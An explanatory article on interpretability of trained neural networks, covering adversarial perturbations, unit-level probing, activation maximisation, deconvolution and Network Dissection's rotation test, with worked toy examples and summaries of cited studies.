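# How adversarial perturbations and unit-level probing reveal the internal structure of trained neural networks

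## Units, layers and directions in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a program that uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. The trained network can classify images very well and still be hard to understand, because no person decided what its intermediate results should represent. To find out, researchers can look for the inputs that make one part of the network respond, switch that part off, or search for the smallest change to an input that changes the output.

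*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) looked for inputs that activate parts of a network and for tiny changes to an input that make the network fail. It concluded that a single unit in a network's upper layers carries no more meaning than a random mixture of units. This raises the question of whether single units are worth interpreting, or whether the test was too coarse to distinguish them from mixtures. The paper also concluded that a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify almost any image, which raises the question of what a network with high accuracy has learned. Testing either question requires defining a few terms first.

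### What a layer computes

A unit, or neuron, is an element of a network that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel on the output of the previous layer. A ReLU layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table with one row of weights per unit, and b is the list of biases.

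For example, a layer of two units might receive an image of three pixels in a row, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Unit A has weights (1, 1, −1), unit B has weights (−1, 1, 1), and both biases are zero. For the image (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which is bright on the left, unit A's sum is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Unit B's sum is −0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.3, which ReLU changes to 0.

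A unit's activation is the number it outputs. A layer's representation of an input is the list of all its units' activations for that input, here (1.3, 0). Szegedy and colleagues write this list as φ(x). Geometrically, φ(x) is a point in a space with one axis per unit. The toy layer has two units, so its space is a plane, while a real layer's space may have thousands of axes.

Without the ReLU step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

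### Directions and the natural basis

A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units, given by a list v with one weight per unit. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the results gives the inner product ⟨φ(x), v⟩. If v has length 1, this measures how far the point φ(x) lies along v. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Szegedy and colleagues write this list as e_i for the i-th unit, so ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩ is the activation of unit i. Together, the e_i form the natural basis, which has one axis per unit.

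Here are three images, with the two units and one arbitrary mixture of them:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Direction v = (0.6, 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), bright on the left | 1.3 | 0 | 0.78 |
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.9), bright on the right | 0 | 1.3 | 1.04 |
| (1, 1, 1), bright all over | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Someone who checked only which image scores highest for each would call unit A a detector of brightness on the left, unit B a detector of brightness on the right, and v a detector of overall brightness. All three labels sound sensible, even though v is a mixture with arbitrary weights. Szegedy and colleagues found the same result in full-size trained networks when they compared e_i with random choices of v.

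Directions also matter because the next layer can access information along them in one step. Before its own ReLU, each unit in that layer computes ⟨φ(x), w⟩ plus a bias, where w is its list of weights. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give this accessibility as one reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve. They consider this hypothesis well supported, but acknowledge that networks can be built to store information in other ways.

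Researchers must still choose which directions to examine, and in some layers the natural basis has no special status. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. No elementwise function such as ReLU acts on these numbers, so one could multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix M and apply the inverse of M to the weights that follow without changing the model's outputs. Every axis would then represent something different.

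Rotating a layer's sums before ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. In the toy layer, the sums for the first image are (1.3, −0.3), and ReLU gives (1.3, 0). Rotating the sums by a quarter turn first gives (0.3, 1.3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1.3, −0.3) instead of (1.3, 0). Swapping the two units before ReLU and swapping them back afterwards gives the same result as ReLU alone, as does multiplying a sum by a positive number before ReLU and dividing by it afterwards. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) identifies permutation and rescaling as the symmetries that ReLU preserves.

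*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports a test on actual networks that applied a random rotation to the first layer's sums before the nonlinearity. The networks were not rotation invariant, and the paper concludes that the directions of individual neurons are significant and can't be replaced by an arbitrary basis. This means that the arithmetic treats the unit axes differently from other directions, which makes it reasonable to ask whether units are meaningful but doesn't show that they are. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis "privileged" and add the same caveat, that features have an incentive to line up with the units but often don't.

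### The loss and its two gradients

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is a number that measures how bad the output is, given the correct label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so a confident correct output has a loss near zero.

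Suppose the toy network uses unit A's activation as its score for the class "left" and unit B's as its score for "right". The image (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) gets scores of 1.3 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.79 and 0.21. If the correct label is "left", the loss is −ln 0.79, or about 0.24.

This loss depends on both the weights and the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A gradient is a list of how fast the loss changes as each number in a set increases. Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to the input is computed with the weights fixed and has one entry per pixel.

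In the example, the loss falls at a rate of about 0.21 as unit A's activation rises. The input gradient is −0.21 times unit A's weights, or (−0.21, −0.21, 0.21), so brightening the third pixel by 0.01 or dimming either of the other two by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.002. The gradient for unit A's weights is −0.21 times the pixels, or (−0.19, −0.11, −0.02). Unit B contributes to neither gradient because its sum is below zero, and ReLU's output stays at zero when that sum changes slightly.

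Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, computes the gradient with respect to the input just as efficiently. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used this input gradient in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find which pixels a class score depends on. They approximated the score near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient. If a pixel's entry is large, a small change to that pixel has a large effect on the score.

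In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) describe training and attacking a classifier as two optimisation problems. Training chooses the weights θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y) for an image x with label y. An attack keeps θ fixed and chooses a small change δ to the image to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y). The change is an adversarial perturbation if a person would still give the image its original label.

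The gradient is only reliable near the image where it was computed. In the toy network, brightening the third pixel by more than 0.3 switches unit B on, which changes the gradient.

### How to measure a small change

Two common measures of a change to an image are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm, and a change can be small by one but large by the other. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel.

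On the three-pixel image, the change (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L-infinity norm of 0.04. The change (0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has an L2 norm of about 0.052 and an L-infinity norm of 0.03, so it is larger than the first change in L2 but smaller in L-infinity. A perturbation budget, the largest size that an experiment allows (usually written ε), is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

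If each of n pixels changes by ε, the change has an L-infinity norm of ε and an L2 norm of ε√n, so the gap between the two norms widens with the number of pixels. For example, a change of 0.01 per pixel in a 784-pixel image has an L2 norm of 0.28. Szegedy and colleagues searched for changes with a small L2 norm. For handwritten digits, they reported the norm divided by √n, which is a typical change per pixel and allows comparison between images of different sizes.

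Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, preferred the max norm and had a concrete reason. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, about 0.004. A classifier has no good reason to react to a change that stays below that limit in every pixel, since the file format could not even record it. (This justifies only very small budgets. Researchers often use much larger ones, particularly on handwritten digits, where a person can still read the image easily.)

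### The images and the networks

Much of the early evidence comes from two collections of images. One of them, MNIST, contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a classifier has 784 inputs, and it sorts the images into ten classes, one for each digit. The task is easy enough that Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier with no hidden units (those between input and output) that got only 7.4% of the test digits wrong. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, the error fell to 1.64%.

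ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Experiments mostly use the subset from its annual competition, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images.

In a fully connected network, every unit has a separate weight for every output of the previous layer. The MNIST networks of Szegedy and colleagues are mostly fully connected, and a name like FC100-100-10 lists the layer sizes. Several of them used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, instead of ReLU. The definitions of activation, representation and direction apply unchanged to these networks.

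A convolutional network suits images better. Each unit slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. Researchers who study single units usually count a whole feature map as one unit. When they need a single activation for it, they might take the highest value in the map.

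AlexNet is the most important convolutional network here. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* as having five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first layer has 96 kernels of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, the first two fully connected layers have 4,096 units each, and the last produces 1,000 class scores. They chose ReLU because networks with it trained several times faster than equivalents with a smooth S-shaped function. A variant of the network won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They count 650,000 neurons in AlexNet by treating each position in a feature map as a separate neuron. If each feature map counts as one unit, the network has about 10,600 units, including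 the outputs.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube.

### Correlational and causal evidence

If unit A is active whenever an image is bright on the left, that is correlational evidence about the unit. Causal evidence requires an intervention. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, counts evidence as causal only if the output changes as predicted when the internal quantity, and nothing else, is changed.

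A unit can track a feature without having any effect on the output. Suppose the layer after the toy layer gave unit A a weight of zero. Unit A would still track brightness on the left, but changing its value would not affect any output. Researchers also train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on a layer's activations to test what can be read from them. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe can also succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

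Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often report correlational findings in causal language. They also argue that if changing some activations changes the output, that supports a claim about those activations under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show that those activations are the only mechanism involved, or that the effect will appear on other kinds of input. *The Weight of Silence* adds that an effect seen under only one type of intervention may be a side effect of that intervention.

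The two conclusions from 2013 rest on different kinds of evidence. Collecting the images that most excite a unit gives correlational evidence. Those images usually share many properties, and because nobody altered them, they can't show which property drives the unit or whether the rest of the network uses it. An adversarial perturbation is an intervention on the pixels. The rest of the image stays the same, so the added change is what flips the output. To find out which units passed the change along, a researcher has to intervene on the units as well.

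## Finding the inputs that excite a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers can also construct an input that maximises the unit's activation, or trace an activation back to the pixels that produced it. By the end of 2013 they had used these methods to find units in image networks that seemed to respond to recognisable things such as faces, text and dogs.

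### Ranking real inputs

A researcher records a unit's activation for each image in a set I that was not used in training, sorts the images by activation and looks for something the top few have in common. In the notation of Szegedy and colleagues, the top image for unit i is the x in I that maximises ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, pointed out that this procedure does not determine how many top images to keep or how to combine them. Often only part of each image causes the high activation, and it is hard to tell by eye which part.

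Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) replaced visual inspection with a measurement in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. Their nine-layer network, QuocNet, learned by reconstructing unlabelled YouTube images. After training, they tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 new images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They classified an image as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded a threshold, and reported the best accuracy among 20 thresholds.

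| Face detector | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the untrained network | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% |

The best neurons for cat faces and human bodies reached 74.8% and 76.7%.

An accuracy of 81.7% still means about 6,800 mistakes. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because Le and colleagues chose the neuron and the threshold on the same images they used to measure accuracy, though the baselines had the same advantage. A more serious problem is that the faces came from one collection of photographs and the other images from ImageNet, so a neuron could score well by responding to some other difference between the two collections. Accuracy dropped to 72.5% after training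 without faces, which suggests that such differences don't fully explain the result. The test on human bodies avoids the problem, since its positive and negative images came from a single collection.

The choice of images or text can also change the label a researcher gives a unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model whose final layer has 768 of them. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported label for the neuron.

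Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators read the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons, and both found a shared pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for sets of ten random sentences. Across four text collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the kinds of sentence furthest along an axis differ between collections. Sentences close together in the space also tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten from one collection may resemble each other because they are neighbours, even if the neuron doesn't encode what they share. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

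Using a neuron's whole range of activations can reduce the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce. So BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but most of the relationships that look clear in one collection don't hold in the others.

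Another partial remedy is to rank inputs from a more varied collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a corpus built from many smaller datasets, but notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

### Synthesising an input

Erhan and colleagues avoided the dependence on a dataset by treating the search as an optimisation problem. They looked for the input x of a fixed length ρ that maximises the activation h(x) of a unit:

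x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

They called this activation maximisation, and it works by gradient ascent:

1. Fill x with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to x, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move x a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale x to length ρ, the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising by much.

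The toy network from the previous section shows why the length has to be fixed. Unit A computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃, so doubling the brightness of an image doubles a positive activation, and the activation has no maximum. Among inputs with the same length as the image (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the one that excites the unit most is about (0.6, 0.6, −0.6). Its activation is about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the image. This input is proportional to the unit's weights, so it describes the unit accurately, but it isn't a possible image because pixels can't have negative brightness. For handwritten digits, Erhan and colleagues tried restricting the pixels to valid values and got worse results. They left the restriction out because they wanted to see the unit's filter, not a realistic image.

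For units in deeper layers, gradient ascent could easily end at a different local maximum on each run. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points per unit, on networks trained on digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, and found that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. These patterns generally didn't strongly activate other units. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer converged to a single pattern, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the images were so simple.

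Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of a network trained on ImageNet. They maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c(I) is the score of class c for image I, and λ sets how heavily to penalise large pixel values. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. They used the score before softmax because the search can raise a softmax probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image look any more like class c. The resulting images often combine several views of an object.

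Fixing or penalising an image's L2 norm doesn't make the image look natural. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it look like noise but leaves its L2 norm unchanged, so neither constraint favours the photograph over the shuffled version. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation without further constraints produces images full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, to which the network responds strongly. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples.

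They don't fully understand why the noise appears, but they think strided convolutions and pooling are an important cause. A strided convolution moves its kernel several pixels at a time. If the kernel is three pixels wide and the stride is two, every second pixel is covered by two kernel positions and the others by only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every second pixel, which produces a checkerboard in two dimensions. Gradient ascent adds this pattern to the image at each step.

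A regulariser is an extra penalty or constraint that steers the search away from such solutions. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, suppresses noise but also real edges. Another option is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes can build up. The most realistic pictures come from using a second model that has learned what natural images look like, but then it's unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second model. Olah and colleagues mostly relied on random transformations, combined with a change of coordinates that gives coarse and fine patterns equal weight in the gradient.

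The main argument for synthetic images is that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. The photographs that most excite a unit may all contain grass because the unit detects grass, or because it detects an animal usually photographed on grass. An image optimised from noise to excite the unit would contain grass only if grass raised the activation.

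A single optimized image can still mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, the synthetic image showed eyes and the curved top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The photographs that activated the unit most supported this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, as a sign that neurons may not be the right units of meaning.

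The input that activates a unit most sometimes doesn't resemble anything that normally activates it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise. If the neuron's activation measures how probable an image is under a Gaussian noise distribution, the image that activates it most is the distribution's mean, a plain grey square. But almost every image drawn from that distribution looks like television static.

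In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that activation maximisation produces almost any image. They added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from images produced during optimisation with 99.49% accuracy. Depending on the classifier's output, the altered unit copied either a unit that responded to feathers, for photographs, or one that responded to doughnuts, for synthetic images. Activation maximisation would therefore depict a doughnut, although the unit ignored doughnuts in photographs. Altering every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

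Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet, because few researchers have to worry that a network has been sabotaged. They generated a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is good evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image differently before reaching the same output. However, the test covers only the units for whole classes, and some difference in the earliest layers is expected.

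They also proved a limit on how well such images can predict a unit's activations. Suppose you know a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and want to predict its activation for a new input. If you guess the midpoint, you will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because another network always exists with the same two extremes but very different values elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, and units in trained networks could be much more predictable.

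### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, kept to real images but tried to isolate the part of each image that mattered. Their method, usually called deconvolution, runs the network's operations in reverse:

1. Run an image through the network. At each max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map, record where that value was.
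2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Put each value back in its recorded position ("unpooling").
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Apply the layer's kernels in reverse, so that each value spreads back over the positions that fed into it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the result is an image.

Zeiler and Fergus applied this to a network similar to AlexNet and showed the nine strongest activations for each feature map in a random selection, next to the original image patches. For one map in layer 5, the patches seemed to have little in common, so ranking alone would probably not have revealed what the map responded to. The reconstructions showed that it responded to the grass behind the objects.

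The reconstructions also suggested a progression through the layers. In networks trained on natural images, first-layer kernels, which act directly on pixels, typically detect edges. Zeiler and Fergus found that layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had maps for parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, while layer 5 had maps for whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. Selecting the maps at random guards against showing only the neat ones. But the labels are Zeiler and Fergus's interpretation of nine examples per map, and the grass map shows that layer 5 doesn't respond only to objects.

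The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer largely missed mid-frequency patterns and that its large stride caused artefacts in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's kernels from 11 to 7 pixels wide and its stride from 4 to 2, which improved the network's accuracy.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is almost the same as computing the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the image. The two methods differ in how they pass the signal back through a ReLU. The gradient computation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU was off for the original image, while deconvolution blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative.

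Discarding negative signals can change which pixels appear to matter. Suppose a unit C in the layer above the toy network subtracts unit B's activation from unit A's. For the image (0.9, 0.7, 0.3), A is 1.3 and B is 0.1, so C is 1.2. Both lower units are on, so C equals 2x₁ − 2x₃ and the middle pixel has no effect on it. The gradient, (2, 0, −2), correctly reflects this. Deconvolution discards the negative signal to B and returns (1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which gives the middle pixel as much importance as each of the other two.

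The method also relies on max-pooling layers, whose recorded positions tie the reconstruction to a particular image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method doesn't always work well in networks without these layers, and proposes a modified version for them.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their reconstructions by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording, for each position, the total activation of the strongest feature map in layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the reconstruction showed the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

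In two other photographs, the strongest map and the classifier depended on different things. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of a dog with people, the strongest map responded to the people's faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. Three photographs are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that the most active unit doesn't always determine the answer.

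### How well people can predict a unit

A good explanation of a unit should help people predict the unit's activation for new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on feature maps from GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for a map, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references made by Olah and colleagues' method, and 92% of the time with the photographs that activated the map most strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Experts did no better than lay people.

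So synthetic images do carry information about a unit, despite the worst-case theorem. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the test images came from the same dataset as the reference photographs. Participants could match the two by any shared property. Borowski and colleagues tested with photographs because people mostly need to understand how networks handle natural images.

Larger networks have more units to divide their features among, but their units were no clearer when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units from nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about a million to 400 million images. Participants scored about 80% with photographs for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than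 GoogLeNet, and some of the most recent were harder.

Synthetic images were again less useful than photographs in every network. They helped more in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations than in an ordinary one, which fits Olah and colleagues' view that the noise in these images is related to adversarial examples.

All these scores come from an easy version of the task, in which one test photograph was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two networks by choosing test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, while keeping the same references. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that the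 less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, but could infer little from them about how it responds to slightly less extreme ones.

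## Whether single units carry more meaning than random directions

When the images that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs, this is good evidence that the unit represents dogs only if a random mixture of units wouldn't produce an equally coherent set of images. Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison in 2013 and saw no difference between units and random mixtures. A stricter test in 2017 showed a large difference, at least in some layers.

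### The 2013 comparison

Szegedy and colleagues ranked images by ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, the activation of a single unit i, and then by ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where v is a random direction, and looked at the top images in each ranking. They used MNIST test digits for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, and ImageNet validation images for AlexNet.

For MNIST, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows the digits that score highest on each of four units and four random directions. It describes one unit as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and that unit's row mixes 0s, 5s and 6s. It describes one random direction as sensitive to a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. The AlexNet rows also looked meaningful for both units and random directions. The paper concludes that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting the activations φ(x), and that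 most of the semantic information is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. It cites word embeddings as a precedent, since directions there capture relations between words although the axes are arbitrary.

The observation has held up, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The evidence was a visual comparison of a few rows of images. The paper reports no score, no count of how many directions produced a coherent row, and no ratings from people who didn't know which rows came from units.

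A bigger problem is that almost any direction could pass this test. Similar images, like similar sentences in BERT, tend to be neighbours in a classifier's upper layers. Suppose the MNIST images form ten tight clusters, one per digit. For any direction v, some cluster lies furthest along it, so the top images all come from that cluster and look alike. In both published sets, at least one row consists almost entirely of 2s. The captions mention particular strokes and loops, but "2" would describe these rows just as well. If clustering alone can produce a coherent row, such a row is weak evidence that the direction has a meaning of its own.

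Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a blind version of the comparison on BERT. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

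This supports the 2013 observation, but the sample was only 25 neurons and 33 random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the study reports no confidence intervals. A rough calculation suggests that these numbers are compatible with a true gap of 15 percentage points in either direction. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report, without giving figures, that in their experience with image networks random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

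### How Network Dissection scores a unit

A more demanding test is whether a unit responds to a concept wherever it appears, and to little else. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built such a test in *Network Dissection* using Broden, a collection of images labelled for 1,197 concepts. These are colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where in an image a lamp is.

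A convolutional unit outputs a feature map, which also has a location for each activation. Network Dissection treats the unit as if its job were to outline a concept:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position of its feature map.
2. Choose a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation exceeds the threshold.
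4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. The counts cover the whole dataset, except for images with no labels of the relevant type.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.
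6. Count the different concepts that the layer's units detect. This is the layer's number of unique detectors.

For example, suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 300 pixels, and 50 pixels are in both groups. The IoU for "lamp" is 50/350, or about 0.14. The 50 marked pixels that aren't lamps and the 250 lamp pixels the unit missed both lower the score. Looking only at the images that activate the unit most would reveal neither kind of error if those images all showed lamps.

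An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because a unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit whose marks all fall on the concept has an IoU of just 0.1, while marks scattered at random would score about 0.005. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks ranked.

The activation threshold has more influence on the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is the colour brown. The strict threshold shows what is specific about a unit's strongest responses but leaves out what its weaker ones have in common.

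### What human raters thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels of units in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Raters saw the 15 image patches that most activated a unit and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people, and the raters didn't know which. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human description.

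| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human phrases rated as descriptive | Network Dissection labels rated as descriptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels were poor in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the units that people could describe. They were best in conv5, the last convolutional layer, but still scored 20 points below the human phrases. Zhou and colleagues report that even there, raters accepted only 39% of the texture labels, compared with 75% of the object labels.

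These ratings support the labels for many units, especially those that respond to objects. They don't show whether units are more meaningful than random directions, because the raters judged only units, using the top-ranked patches for each.

### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues tested the 2013 claim by rotating the axes of a layer. If most directions correspond to some concept, the rotated axes should have about as many detectors as the original units, even if the concepts are different. If training aligns concepts with individual units, rotation should reduce the number of detectors.

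The experiment used the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205. Let f(x) be the layer's activations and let Q be a random 256-by-256 rotation matrix. The rotated representation is r = Qf(x). Each entry of r is the activation along a new direction that mixes all 256 units, with weights that are typically about 1/16 in magnitude.

The rest of the network expects f(x), so it has to undo the rotation first. This gives a new function g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q. For a rotation, Qᵀ is also the inverse, so

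g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

The network gives the same output for every image, and only the axes along which a researcher reads the layer have changed.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues also applied partial rotations Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the axes unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The number of detectors fell in both networks, and fell more in the scene network, which had started with more.

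This is strong evidence that units differ from random directions. The two sets of axes carry the same information, come from the same network and are tested against the same list of concepts, so none of these factors can explain the drop.

For several concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit with the best rotated direction. The top patches for the best rotated "head" direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than the best unit's. Someone who looked only at the top patches could easily have judged the two equally good, which also helps explain why the 2013 comparison missed the difference.

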